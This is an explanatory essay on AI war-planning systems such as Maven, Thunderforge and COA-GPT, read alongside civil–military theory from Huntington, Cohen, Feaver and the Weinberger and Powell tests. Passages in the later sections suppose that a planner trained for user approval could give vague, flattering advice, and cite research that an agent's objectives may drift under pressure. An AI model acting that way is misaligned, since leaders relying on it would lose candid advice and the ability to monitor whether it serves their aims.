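# Uncertain Political Aims in AI War Planning: Civil–Military Dialogue and Machines That Ask

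## What do AI war planners do today, and where do their aims come from?

War planning turns a government's aims into military action. Political leaders say what a war is for, at least in principle, and military staffs work out which forces should go where, in what order and at what risk. In recent years armed forces, above all those of the United States, have begun handing parts of that staff work to AI systems. An AI war planner is an AI system that proposes, compares or revises strategic or operational plans, whether it only advises or also directs forces.

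Such a system needs an aim to plan for, but leaders often go to war with aims that are vague, disputed within their own cabinets, or still forming during the fighting. The system can optimize for the aim as written, or it can treat the written aim as evidence of what the leader wants and ask for clarification.

### Aims, objectives and tasks

Suppose a coastal state closes a strait to foreign shipping with mines, missile batteries on the cliffs and small armed boats in the inlets. A government some distance away, whose grain and oil pass through the strait, wants it reopened.

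War aims are the political results a government wants from a war. Here the government wants merchant ships to go through the strait again. A military objective is a condition the armed forces try to bring about because it should serve the aim, such as putting the batteries out of action or clearing a channel of mines. A task is a piece of work for a particular unit, such as having two named ships sweep one lane by Thursday.

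Destroying the batteries and reopening the strait are different goals, and either can be achieved without the other. The air force may destroy every battery on the cliffs and the strait may stay shut anyway, because no insurer will cover a tanker in water where one mine might remain. Or diplomats may negotiate its reopening with every battery still standing. "Reopened" is also ambiguous. It could mean open to everybody or only to the government's own ships, for this harvest or permanently, and with or without a toll. It is also unclear whether the leader would want to replace the government on the cliffs if that were the only lasting way to keep the strait open. She may have firm answers to some of these questions and may never have thought about the others.

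Officials and officers then turn her aim into a plan. She tells her advisers that she wants the strait open within a month and doesn't want the neighbouring power drawn in. The defence ministry turns this into a directive with a deadline, a list of available forces and a ban on flights within fifty miles of the neighbour's border. From the directive, the regional commander writes a commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and desired end state. The planning staff then drafts courses of action, which are alternative ways of carrying out the operation, each with its own forces, timing and risks. The commander picks one or refers the choice back up the chain of command.

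The reasons behind a leader's aims get lost as the aims pass down the chain of command. The leader's worry about the neighbour reaches the staff as a line on a map. If the line gets in the way of the best plan, an officer who doesn't know about the worry can't tell whether fifty miles matters or whether thirty would have satisfied the leader. An AI planner at the bottom of the chain starts from the same line, also without the reason for it.

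### What the systems do

Most of the AI now in use works at the level of tasks and objectives. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, a software platform that the American data company Palantir develops for the US government. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a single map-based screen that combines drone video, satellite images, radar and intelligence reports. Computer-vision models draw a yellow box around a possible target. The user compares the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and can order the strike from the same screen. Language models have since been added, and a former chief technology officer of Maven told the journalist Katrina Manson that they can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action.

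Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in May that Maven had over 50,000 users, and that Maven and a companion data platform had enabled American forces to strike more than 13,000 targets in the war with Iran (*Written Statement for the Record*). The CSIS estimate of roughly 80,000 users is extrapolated from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. In Stanley's view, the war has settled the question of whether Maven works. The strike count does show that Maven can help forces carry out tasks, but it doesn't show whether the United States got the political result it wanted.

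Use of Maven is still spreading. A licence agreement of 1 October made it available to every Marine Corps command, including the reserves, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026) reports that Poland had also signed a contract for it by the end of November. NATO's own version reached full readiness in June, but Germany and France have kept it out of their national forces, according to TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*, a Polish report that draws on Reuters.

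According to MeriTalk, the Pentagon unveiled Agent Network on 25 June 2026. An agent is a program that carries out a multi-step job for a user. The Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, says in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* that the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. It adds that the network does not select or strike targets on its own. The office in charge became the Super Intelligence Office in November, but its programmes continue, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

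Thunderforge comes closer to planning in the full sense. It is a Pentagon project for the Pacific and European commands, with Scale AI as a contractor. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that it would draft operations plans, concept plans and orders, and would run courses of action through automated wargames to compare their risks. The 36 percent time saving cited for it is best treated as the vendor's number. Scale AI claims that cut in strategic and operational planning time on a sponsored page, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) attributes the same figure to an unnamed "leading defense research organization" and applies it only to mission analysis, an early step of planning. In that step a staff reads its orders and works out what they require, so software that speeds it up is working on the interpretation of the aim, however much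 time it saves.

An article in War on the Rocks explains why headquarters want AI systems. No commander can absorb the intelligence, the state of friendly forces, the terrain and the supply problems all at once, so staff officers each study one part and report their judgments to the commander. AI systems can do much of the gathering and comparing. Officers then shift from building the analysis to questioning it, and the commander still decides how much risk to accept.

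All of these systems advise, while people choose the aims and approve the plans. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, make the same distinction for the decision to go to war. Humans remain the final arbiters when they use decision-support systems, whereas automated self-defence could in effect delegate the start of a war to a machine. They expect AI to contribute more directly to such decisions soon. Human control may also weaken at lower levels of command. A US Government Accountability Office report lists a Marine Corps trial of agents that help battalions make decisions when they have lost contact with command, according to AiF's *Пентагон намерен внедрить ИИ в бронетехнику и морские беспилотники*, a Russian news summary that is not a strong source.

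### The Nellis test

The result that supporters of AI planning cite most comes from a September 2025 Air Force experiment in Las Vegas, the third in a series called DASH. Six companies and one in-house Air Force team brought software, and American, Canadian and British operators worked on the same kind of problem: planning an airstrike, moving aircraft whose base was damaged, or protecting a disabled ship that was adrift. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley), the Air Force's own account, reports that the software produced courses of action in under a minute, and that 97 percent of the best tool's solutions were viable and tactically valid. The human operators typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their options met that standard.

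That gap is probably real, but smaller than it looks. The 97 percent belongs to the best-performing tool, from a single vendor, while the 48 percent describes the operators generally. That vendor's developers had also normalized the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the narrative material so that the software could process them, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). War on the Rocks points out that the experiment was a two-week sprint. The officers in charge had deliberately picked problems outside the operators' normal training, and one participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training. Human staff added weather effects by hand. Colonel John Ohlund, who oversaw the work, told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that drafting courses of action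 is one of the thirteen steps that lead to an executable plan. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that in the previous round of the series, software wrote plans about 400 times faster than human staff, but not all of the plans would have worked.

Humans and software received the same briefing pack of about twenty pages, which ran from the commander's intent to tables of missile performance, so the aim was already set when planning began. A "viable" plan was roughly one that could work given limits such as fuel and the mix of forces. The scoring did not measure whether a tool would notice that the intent was out of date or could be read in two ways.

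### The War College exercises

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a wargame about the Pacific, one of two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025. One team could use Donovan, a Scale AI system running OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network, and asked it for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The officers noticed this half an hour into play, but one of them still deferred to the system, saying, "The machine said it was okay."

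In the other exercise, student strategists worked out American policy after a Chinese cyber-attack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than the machine's first recommendation. The machine's output left out Taiwan because neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned it. The students' proposal left it out too, and the human facilitator had to point out the gap. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that language models cannot reason their way to something without precedent in their data. They call their evidence anecdotal, and two classroom exercises can't support such a general claim, especially since GPT-4o is well behind current models and the students also missed Taiwan. In this exercise, though, the software worked on the problem as posed and so left out a national interest that nobody had written down.

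### Three ways to give a planner an aim

A fixed objective is a goal that a planner treats as complete and correct and tries to maximize. Someone picks a measure, such as the probability that the cliff batteries are out of action by day ten, and the software searches for the plan that scores highest. A Scale AI paper promoting agents for warfare describes running millions of simulations to optimize courses of action "to maximize the probability of victory". The phrase is promotional, but it shows that someone has to define victory beforehand in terms a simulation can score. A fixed objective is very likely the best design for a refuelling schedule, but it is dangerous for the strait. If the measure counts only batteries, the insurers don't affect the score, and the software will choose a plan that runs any risk with the neighbouring power for a slightly better chance of knocking out the last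 launcher, unless someone has included the neighbour in the measure or set a limit.

Some planners work from written intent instead of a score. They look for plans that fit the stated purpose, end state and limits, and leave the weighing to people. The Nellis tools roughly fit this description, as does COA-GPT, an experimental Army planner that soldiers tried out in California in July 2026. In the US Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), its programme manager, Amar Marathe, names "clearly communicating intent to machines" as a major scientific hurdle. His team lets leaders draw on a shared map so that the software is less likely to misread them. That helps a leader who knows what she wants but words it clumsily. It doesn't help with the question of the toll, which she has not considered.

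Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that established methods assume, among other things, that a system's objective does not change. They argue that an agent's objectives may shift under operational pressure, so a planner that kept to the commander's intent in trials may not do so in the field.

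The remaining design treats the aim itself as uncertain. The planner assigns probabilities to several possible goals of its principal, the person or body it acts for. For the strait, it might assign a 60 percent probability that the leader wants ships moving again under any tolerable arrangement, and 40 percent that she wants the coastal state never to be able to close the strait again. Escorts and minesweeping would serve the first aim, while the second would call for a long campaign against the cliffs, and perhaps against the coastal state's government. Because the best plan depends on which aim she has, the planner has a reason to ask her before it recommends anything. Assistance games, mathematical models in which a machine must learn a person's goal while helping with it, formalize this idea.

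The Pentagon's announcement of Agent Network doesn't describe this kind of exchange. Options go up to the commander without any question about their purpose. A good staff officer already has some of this exchange by phone, when she calls the ministry to ask what the fifty miles are meant to prevent.

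## Should leaders hand over their aims and step back, or keep arguing with their planners?

An officer who phones the ministry to ask what a fifty-mile limit is for may be doing her job well or meddling in politics. Scholars of civil–military relations, who study how governments control and use their armed forces, have argued about this since the 1950s. Some think a leader should state her aim and leave the soldiers to achieve it. Others think she and her commanders should keep arguing about both the aim and the methods for as long as the war lasts.

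### Huntington's bargain

The American political scientist Samuel Huntington developed the hands-off position, which he called objective control, in *The Soldier and the State* (1957). He wanted to know how a liberal country could keep an army strong enough to face the Soviet Union and still be sure of controlling it.

Huntington argues that war is an expertise of its own, the "management of violence". Officers spend a career acquiring it and come to share what he called a "military mind", an outlook quite unlike that of the liberal society around them. Politicians have neither the expertise nor the outlook, and Huntington did not think they needed either.

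In Huntington's scheme, policy belongs to civilians, who decide whether to fight and what for, while officers advise on how. An officer should work out the military solution first and then alter it on the advice of his political advisers. Huntington knew that military and political decisions could overlap. If a commander decided something on purely military grounds and then discovered political implications he hadn't known about, he was to let the politicians decide.

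The two sides then make a bargain in which civilians leave officers alone in military matters and officers keep out of politics altogether. *The Soldier and the State* says, in a passage quoted in Classics of Strategy's *Civil-Military Relations*, that such officers will carry out "the wishes of any civilian group which secures legitimate authority". Huntington expected autonomy to make officers obedient, because those free to perfect their craft come to regard political meddling as unprofessional. He also expected it to make them effective, because specialists would be running the fighting. He even thought professional standards could justify disobeying a statesman's "militarily absurd" order, provided the matter had no political side at all.

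Major General William Rapp, a former commandant of the U.S. Army War College, wrote that soldiers have been raised on "Huntingtonian logic" since they were junior lieutenants.

### What Lincoln and Churchill asked

Eliot Cohen, a professor of strategic studies at Johns Hopkins University, called the view that leaders should set aims and step back the "normal theory" and attacked it in *Supreme Command* (2002). He studied Abraham Lincoln in the American Civil War, Georges Clemenceau in the First World War, Winston Churchill in the Second and David Ben-Gurion in Israel's war of 1948. None of them stepped back, and according to a Hoover Institution account, they prodded their generals "often to the point of exasperation". Cohen called this the unequal dialogue, in which both sides speak bluntly throughout the war and nobody doubts that the civilian has the final say. He told a Harvard audience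 that it was "not about bullying or intimidation" (The Harvard Crimson, 2002).

Connelly (2010), in *The Unequal Professional Dialogue*, a paper for the US Army's staff college, sets out Cohen's reasons why leaders should keep arguing with their planners. War is political even in its details. Generals also disagree with one another, so somebody has to choose between them, and an officer who rose to the top in peacetime may be the wrong one for this particular war. Churchill, for instance, had to decide whether to speed up the Atlantic convoys by two knots. Ships in a faster convoy would be safer, but those too slow to join would be in more danger, at a time when Britain's survival depended on these shipments. Setting the convoys' speed therefore meant making a political choice about how to share out that risk.

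Lincoln's case is mostly about finding the right general. Owens (2013) writes in *What Military Officers Need to Know about Civil-Military Relations* that Lincoln constantly pressed George McClellan to take the offensive in Virginia in 1862, while McClellan constantly complained of having too few troops. The pressure never turned McClellan into an attacking general. Lincoln dismissed him that November and kept looking until he found Ulysses Grant, whose concept of war mirrored his own, according to an essay in the Claremont Review of Books.

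Churchill questioned his generals' assumptions. In January 1941 Home Forces held an exercise called "Victor", in which the Germans invaded Norfolk. Hillsdale College reproduces Churchill's note of 30 March about the exercise, which had assumed that the enemy could land five divisions, two of them armoured, against heavy opposition and have them all in action within 48 hours. Cohen, in *Churchill and His Generals*, relates that Churchill then asked for the same officers to plan landing an identical force on the French coast, at the same distance from its fighter cover and with the Germans in control of the Channel. If British planners thought they could not do it, they had a reason to doubt that the Germans could.

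Cohen thinks Churchill's military judgment was only occasionally better than that of his commanders. But they usually changed their view when they had no plausible answer to one of his awkward questions, and he changed his when they did.

### Does stepping back work?

Vietnam and the Gulf War of 1991, long the favourite examples of the normal theory's defenders, don't support it well. The defenders say that civilians picked bombing targets from the White House in Vietnam and lost, but kept out of the way in the Gulf and won. Cohen argues that in Vietnam President Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, looked at the wrong details and never tested the army's strategy of attrition against what was happening in the field. In the Gulf, according to Owens, civilian leaders did interfere. They rejected General Norman Schwarzkopf's early plan for a frontal assault into southern Kuwait,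 which was unlikely to destroy the three Republican Guard divisions that were the main military objective. The revised plan was much better.

In *Paradoxes of Professionalism* (2020), Risa Brooks, a political scientist at Marquette University, challenges Huntington's premises by identifying three paradoxes in them. Officers who consider themselves apolitical by definition may not notice when they are acting politically. A norm that secures deference to civilian authority can weaken civilian control, if control means that the war serves the leader's purposes. And an army that concentrates on its own craft may become very good at fighting battles that serve no larger purpose.

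Her opening example is Afghanistan in 2009. President Obama's overall goal was to prevent foreign terrorists from attacking the United States. General Stanley McChrystal, the commander in Afghanistan, pushed for a large counterinsurgency campaign and a controversial increase in troops. Ten years later he reflected that perhaps he should have made do with fewer, but that as a "technician" he had needed the troops to achieve his operational objectives. His plan was a sound answer to the question he thought he was answering. The gap between his objectives and Obama's goal is the same as the one between the cliff batteries and the strait, except that the planner here was a gifted human officer instead of software.

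The hands-off model also assumes that the leader knows her aim before she asks for advice. General Martin Dempsey, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in 2015 that officers learn to start with a clear objective and plan a campaign to reach it, while elected officials are "hardwired to ask for options first and then reverse-engineer objectives". Brooks takes this as evidence that officers trained on Huntington will see a leader's ordinary way of thinking as a failure to do her part. Dempsey put the chance of getting a well-crafted objective at the start at "almost zero", though whether anyone can make leaders state clear ones beforehand is a separate dispute.

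A leader who steps back also finds it harder to learn whether her aim is being served. During President Trump's first term, commanders got wide latitude over raids and air strikes. In October 2017 the command in Afghanistan began keeping data on the Afghan security forces secret, and in April 2019 it stopped its regular district-by-district assessments of how much of the population the Taliban controlled. Brooks reads this delegation as an example of Huntington's model, although she allows that Trump may simply have wanted to please the troops.

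The problem had older roots. Dempsey, Cohen and colleagues, in *Why a Political Sensibility Is Important to Successful Military Command*, point out that four presidents in a row were uneasy about a long commitment to Afghanistan, while the military pursued a plan that by its own account needed at least a generation. (These are Jason Dempsey and Raphael Cohen, not the general or the author of *Supreme Command*.)

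Huntington's defenders can reply that he required civilians to set policy, and that presidents who dislike a plan for twenty years without stopping it are not setting policy. In 2007 the political scientist Michael Desch still recommended a return to the old division of labour, in which civilians defer on tactics and operations and officers submit completely on grand strategy and politics. The reply is a fair defence of the theory, but it doesn't help much in practice, because Huntington's safeguard depends on the commander noticing that a decision has become political, and his norms discourage officers from thinking about politics at all.

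### Did Cohen only study winners?

All four of Cohen's leaders won, so a critic can fairly ask how many other prying, argumentative leaders lost their wars and were left out of the book. Cohen replies in the book that great statesmen do occasionally exist and that their skill is worth studying for its own sake, even if political scientists prefer theories about institutions and social forces. That is a good reason to read about Churchill, but it doesn't tell an ordinary prime minister what will happen if she copies him. Cohen's remark that Churchill's judgment was often no better than his generals' is more useful here, because it suggests that much of the benefit came from asking questions, which lesser leaders can also do.

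The Iraq war soon tested Cohen's argument. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, pushed General Tommy Franks to plan the 2003 invasion with a ground force about two-fifths the size of the one used in 1991. Critics called this meddling by theorists. Cohen, who supported the war, defended Rumsfeld in an afterword to the 2003 paperback, arguing that he had political reasons for wanting a smaller force. It would be easier to withdraw if the president decided not to fight, and it would put less strain on Kuwait, the only available base. A quick attack might also save the oil fields from sabotage. Cohen wrote that the planning and conduct of the war "followed the model of the unequal dialogue" and that, in that respect at least, "Rumsfeld won his war." He also noted that American forces had seemed unprepared for the collapse of order afterwards.

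By 2005, with the occupation going badly and his eldest son about to deploy to Iraq, he had second thoughts. He told the *Washington Post* that he had never imagined civilian and military leaders would treat the post-combat period as secondary to Franks's campaign. By then, far more Americans had died in that period than in the invasion. He still thought the basic case for the war was sound, but he regretted recommending it without enough regard for whether those in charge could carry it out.

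Dialogue over Iraq was probably failing in some respects and absent in others. Rumsfeld argued hard about how to reach Baghdad, and the argument changed the plan, but there seems to have been too little argument about the occupation. Connelly traces the early trouble to agreement. Politicians and officers had long shared the view that the military should not lead in nation-building, and from 2004 to 2006 the president, Rumsfeld and the commanders all favoured a small force. Because they agreed, they had little reason to question each other. The War College students who left Taiwan out of their proposal were in a similar position until a facilitator spoke up.

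Cohen's theory can be defended by counting every failure as a case where the dialogue was missing, but then no failure can count against it. Huntington's admirers protect his theory in much the same way when they say that civilians never really stepped back or never really set a policy. The Iraq war is consistent with the modest claim that questions help with whatever somebody thinks to question, but not with the stronger claim that a questioning leader will get the war right.

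### Working, shirking and the surge

Peter Feaver, another political scientist, does not assume that professional pride is enough to make officers do what civilians want. In *Armed Servants* (2003) he treats the civilian as a principal and the officer as an agent, the economists' word for someone who does a job on a principal's behalf and usually knows more about it. The agent can work, which means doing what the principal wants in the way she wants it, or he can shirk, which here means resisting her wishes more than being lazy. A general may drag his feet, leak to a newspaper, or inflate the number of troops an unwelcome option would need so that the leader drops it.

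The leader's remedies are monitoring and punishment. She can call for reports, send inspectors or ask rival officers, but all of this takes time and uses up goodwill. The general weighs how far his preferences differ from hers, how likely she is to find out if he shirks, and what she would do about it. The more his aims for the war differ from hers, the more monitoring he needs. On this view, Huntington and Cohen recommend different amounts of monitoring, and either may be right, depending on the general. Brooks reports that Feaver found officers shirking during the Cold War despite their professionalism. Owens describes later foot-dragging and leaks as "rampant" under President Clinton and again under Rumsfeld.

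In late 2006 President George W. Bush decided to send more troops to Iraq (the surge) against the recommendation of his key commanders. Feaver (2011), in *The Right to Be Right*, uses the case to criticize two camps. Professional supremacists, as he calls them, want to protect the military's voice from civilian mismanagement, and on their advice there would have been no surge. Civilian supremacists want informed civilians to direct the key decisions even over military objections. Feaver thinks that if Bush had followed them to the letter, a revolt of the generals might have destroyed domestic political support for the policy, and that Bush's hybrid approach did better than either camp's would have.

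The evidence that the commanders opposed the surge is firmer than the claim about a revolt that never happened. Feaver was on Bush's National Security Council staff at the time, as Duck of Minerva's *Civ-Mil Relations in the 21st Century* notes in reporting the journalist Tom Ricks's attack on Feaver's article. Replies by two other scholars appear with Feaver's response in Betts, Desch and Feaver (2011), *Civilians, Soldiers, and the Iraq Surge Decision*. Owens's opinion piece, *Our Generals Almost Cost Us Iraq*, goes further than Feaver, alleging that officers worked to undermine the surge after Bush had chosen it.

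The revolt isn't the only reason to think that overruling generals hurts a leader politically. Payne (2023) studies how leaders try to avoid the domestic penalty for appearing to go against the military, and the surge is one of its cases. In a 2013 survey that Brooks cites, 83 percent of American civilians agreed that in wartime the president should basically follow the generals' advice. A leader who overrules a well-regarded AI planner could one day face similar pressure, especially if the planner's recommendation leaked.

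### How far the comparison with machines goes

Objective control looks a good deal like giving a machine a fixed objective, since in both all the skill goes into the means. Unequal dialogue looks more like objective uncertainty, in which the planner treats the aim itself as open. On this comparison, the record in Afghanistan and Iraq counts against the fixed objective, because capable people working to a settled aim produced plans that served it badly or left out half the problem.

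The comparison is loose, though, even apart from the differences between people and software. Huntington's officer is more flexible than an optimizer, because he is meant to stop when he meets a political question. In Cohen's stories, the leader asks most of the questions. Churchill tested his generals' beliefs in his note about Norfolk but did not clarify what he himself wanted. A planner that is unsure of its objective has to question the leader instead, which officers find hard to do.

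Connelly's explanation is that officers normally treat an objective from higher headquarters as fixed and argue only about ways and means. His example is Colin Powell, a retired general and Bush's secretary of state, who later described spending two and a half hours trying to talk the president out of invading Iraq. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, Powell had learned as a soldier to keep his advice within the goals his boss had set, and Bush came away thinking they had discussed tactics.

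Powell's habits came from his career, and a machine doesn't have one. Connelly tells a similar story about General René Cogny, who came to doubt the French operation at Dien Bien Phu in 1954 after proposing it. His staff wrote a blunt analysis, but he sent his superior a vaguer one. Staff officers can be blunt because they stand behind their chief and won't bear the consequences. An AI planner has no promotion to lose either, so it could in principle be as blunt as Cogny's staff. Whether it is depends on how its developers train it, and training that rewards users' approval could lead it to give vague advice, as Cogny did.

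Planning software also has no career to lose, so a government can't punish it, and punishment is half of Feaver's mechanism. McChrystal lost his command in 2010 after *Rolling Stone* printed disrespectful remarks by him and his staff, and Cohen told *The American Interest* that the dismissal had gained Obama credibility with the military. He thought Clinton would have had a better relationship with his generals if he had fired a couple of them. Switching off one software planner does not deter the others. A government can punish the company that built the software or the officer who relied on it, but it can control the software itself only by monitoring it and getting the design right beforehand.

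In surveys from the late 1990s, 28 percent of elite American veterans thought it appropriate for an officer to retire or resign in protest over an unwise order. A 2013 survey put the figure at 63 percent. Brooks finds this alarming because a general who resigns on the eve of a decision can turn the public against it, which limits an elected leader's choices. The historian Richard Kohn, whom Owens quotes, also rejects resignation over policy and says that the military's job is to advise and then carry out lawful orders. An AI planner that cannot resign spares the leader that pressure, but it also deprives her of a warning. When a general threatens to resign, she can tell that he thinks the order is badly wrong, because he has something to lose. Software can object to every order without risking anything, and she may soon stop reading its objections.

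Generals also differ from one another. They are "not interchangeable cogs in a machine", Cohen said in the same interview, and their disagreements are useful to a leader. Clemenceau could judge between Ferdinand Foch, who pressed for the offensive, and Philippe Pétain, who pressed for the defensive. If every headquarters runs the same software, a leader who asks for a second opinion may get the same one. Using AI planners from several companies would help, unless the companies had trained them on much the same material.

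The difference most relevant to uncertain aims is how much a general knows without being told. Although Huntington described a separate military mind, a commander usually comes from the same country as the leader, lived through the same recent wars and may have worked with her for years. He can often guess that she cares far more about the neighbouring power than about one more missile battery, which keeps him from some mistakes that her written directive would allow. A language model trained on the country's newspapers and histories has part of this background, but it has no record of the meeting where she explained what frightened her about the border unless somebody has told it.

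## Can leaders be made to state clear aims before using force?

Many American officers came home from Vietnam believing that the country had lost partly because nobody in Washington had said clearly what the war was for. In the years that followed, defence leaders pressed presidents to settle the aim before sending troops. If presidents could do that, an AI planner would have much less need to treat the aims it received as uncertain.

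### The lesson of Vietnam

In 1974 Douglas Kinnard, a retired brigadier general and Vietnam veteran, sent a 60-item questionnaire to 173 Army generals who had commanded there. He published the answers in *The War Managers* (1977). Frank Jones of the US Army War College reports that 64 percent of the generals replied. Of those who replied, 68 percent called the war's objectives either "not as clear as they might have been" or "rather fuzzy" and in need of rethinking as the war went on.

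History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard* quotes Kinnard's summary that almost 70 percent of the generals who managed the war "were uncertain of its objectives". That is stronger than their answers, since a general can think an objective less clear than it might have been and still know roughly what it is. The 68 percent also comes to about 75 men, fewer than half of those Kinnard wrote to. It is still remarkable that so many senior commanders admitted this, and they weren't simply shifting the blame to Washington. About 58 percent thought the Army's search-and-destroy tactics had been unsound from the beginning or had become so, and 61 percent said the body counts were often inflated.

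Unclear aims probably contributed to the use of body counts in Vietnam, because a headquarters that can't tell how close it is to a political result will count something it can see. More than half of Kinnard's generals called the kill ratio a misleading measure of progress. Planning software with the kill ratio as its fixed objective might have raised it more efficiently than any staff, without being any more useful.

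The best-known version of the complaint comes from Harry Summers, an infantry colonel, in *On Strategy* (1982). In *Lessons* (1983), an essay for the *Wilson Quarterly*, he retells an old Army joke in which Pentagon officials in 1969 feed a computer the population, industry and armed forces of the United States and North Vietnam and ask when America will win. The computer answers, "You won in 1964!" American forces, Summers writes, won every major battle and still lost the war. He thinks the president had a duty to define the war's aims, but Johnson's civilian advisers always wanted to keep their options open. In July 1965 McNamara persuaded Johnson to approve a force of more than 200,000 with no assurance that it would be enough even to prop up the government in Saigon. Clark Clifford, defence secretary during the crisis of 1968, asked for the plan to win the war and found that there wasn't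 one. Nobody could tell him how long winning would take or how many more men it would need.

Johnson did have aims, though, and the essay mentions several. He wanted the bombing to raise morale in South Vietnam and push the North towards a settlement. He wanted to keep China out, which is one reason he ruled out invading the North. He also feared that the war would wreck the Great Society, his domestic programme. These aims conflicted, and he never really chose between them. Summers thinks the Joint Chiefs, the heads of the armed services, should have pressed him to choose in early 1965 by quietly threatening to resign. That might have made Johnson see that he had to choose, but the Chiefs could not have chosen for him.

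### Weinberger's tests and Powell's

In October 1983 a truck bomb in Beirut killed 241 American servicemen, most of them Marines. The State Department had insisted on sending the Marines as a "presence" between the factions in Lebanon's civil war, under rules that limited how they could defend themselves, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Use of Force*. A "presence" has no finishing point that a commander can plan for. On 28 November 1984 Ronald Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, told the National Press Club that the country should pass six tests before sending troops into combat abroad. As Weinberger (1984), in *The Uses of Military Power*, set them out, they ask the following of leaders:

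1. The fight must matter to a vital interest of the United States or its allies, so leaders have to say why this place is worth a war.
2. If they send combat troops, they must send enough of them and intend to win. Leaders who won't pay for their objective should send nobody, although a small force will do for a small objective.
3. They must define their political and military objectives clearly and know precisely how the forces will achieve them.
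4. They must keep checking whether the forces still fit the objectives, and adjust if necessary.
5. They need reasonable assurance that the public and Congress will support them, which means being candid about the threat.
6. They must treat combat as a last resort.

Colin Powell, who had worked for Weinberger and later became chairman of the Joint Chiefs, carried these ideas into the 1990s. Journalists coined the term "Powell doctrine", which usually means overwhelming force and a clear exit strategy. His article *U.S. Forces*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in the winter of 1992/93, is less strict than that (Powell, 1992). In it, he denies that there is any fixed set of rules for using force and calls it dangerous to set one up, partly because an enemy would then know what to expect. He asks leaders to satisfy themselves that the political objective is important, clearly defined and understood,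 that the risks are acceptable, and that force can work alongside diplomatic and economic policy. If so, they must give the forces "clear and unambiguous objectives", as quoted in Milestone Documents' *Colin Powell*.

A president cannot meet Powell's conditions before planning starts, because she cannot judge whether the risks are acceptable until planners have worked out what the operation would involve.

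### Force as a threat, and aims that depend on the price

There are three arguments for the tests. Weinberger thought that a government that used its forces casually, without a clear idea of what it hoped to achieve, would lose its troops' trust, and then its recruits. He also thought that governments that commit forces gradually almost always send too few. Finally, when a leader states an aim, Congress and the public can hold her to it.

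George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, objected that force must also back diplomacy. A government that will fight only when its vital interests are at stake, its public is supportive and its military plan is in order can't convincingly threaten force in a smaller dispute, and an opponent who has read the tests knows that. Years later, when Powell was reluctant to intervene in Bosnia, Madeleine Albright asked him what the point of his superb military was "if we can't use it", as Military Strategy Magazine recounts. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Tinkering With Deadly Force*, the congressman Les Aspin divided the two sides into an "All-or-Nothing" school and a "Limited Objectives" school, which accepted air strikes meant only to send an adversary a political signal.

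Shultz was right that a threat can be a proper use of armed forces, but threats are hard to plan. The Johnson administration hoped that more bombing would show Hanoi how committed America was, and it raised sorties over the North from 55,000 in 1965 to 148,000 in 1966. Summers calls this poor psychology, and the planners had no way of knowing how many sorties would be convincing. If the leader in the example of the closed strait sends a squadron to frighten the coastal state into talks, her staff needs to know what reply she hopes for and what she will do if none comes. Asking her for an end state, the conditions that should hold when the operation is over, will probably not reveal either.

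The deeper objection is that a leader's aims depend on what proves possible and how much must be sacrificed for it. Weinberger partly concedes this when he explains the need for reassessment, writing that conditions and objectives "invariably change" during a conflict. They did in the 2026 war with Iran. He also quotes the Prussian war theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who wrote that no one should start a war without knowing what he intends to achieve by it. But Clausewitz wrote in the same book that a political aim must adapt to its means, which can change it radically. A leader can follow both pieces of advice if she treats her first statement of the aim as a draft, but it is then harder to commit herself "wholeheartedly".

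The 1991 Gulf War, which admirers of the Powell doctrine hold up as the model, shows that a clear military objective doesn't settle what should follow victory. Davidson, Brooking and Fernandes (2016), in *Mending the Broken Dialogue*, a study for the Council on Foreign Relations, point out that General Schwarzkopf went into the ceasefire talks with no clear guidance from the White House, no diplomatic instructions from the State Department and no senior civilian present. He let the Iraqi army keep flying helicopters, which unintentionally helped it kill thousands of Shia and Kurdish rebels. He had known what he was supposed to do to the Iraqi army in Kuwait, but not what sort of Iraq his government wanted afterwards, a question that became urgent once the war was won.

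### The broken dialogue

Janine Davidson, a former Pentagon official, argues in *Civil‐Military Friction and Presidential Decision Making* (2013) that presidents and their generals regularly frustrate each other for institutional reasons, although their quarrels look personal or political. Officers learn an extremely detailed planning process that assumes a kind of guidance civilians can seldom provide.

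When a crisis breaks out, the president asks what the armed forces could do, and the planners ask what end state she wants. They need to know because the answer determines how many brigades must go, what transport and supplies they need, and which other plans will lose forces. But the president can't answer yet. Whether she wants to overthrow the government on the cliffs or only clear the mines depends on what each would cost, how many people would die and how likely it is to work, which is what she was asking the planners. Davidson and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg dilemma.

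Eventually the White House gives partial guidance and a short deadline. The regional command has time to work out only one course of action properly, so it adds a larger and a smaller version in less detail and hardly considers any other end state. The president receives what looks like one plan in three sizes and suspects the generals are limiting her choices. The generals think she can't make up her mind. Peter Feaver and Richard Kohn, in an article that the National Defense University gives senior officers to read, add that the two sides want decisions at different times. Civilians put decisions off to keep the president's choices open, while officers want them early so they have longer to prepare. Feaver and Kohn describe the result as a "dialogue of the deaf".

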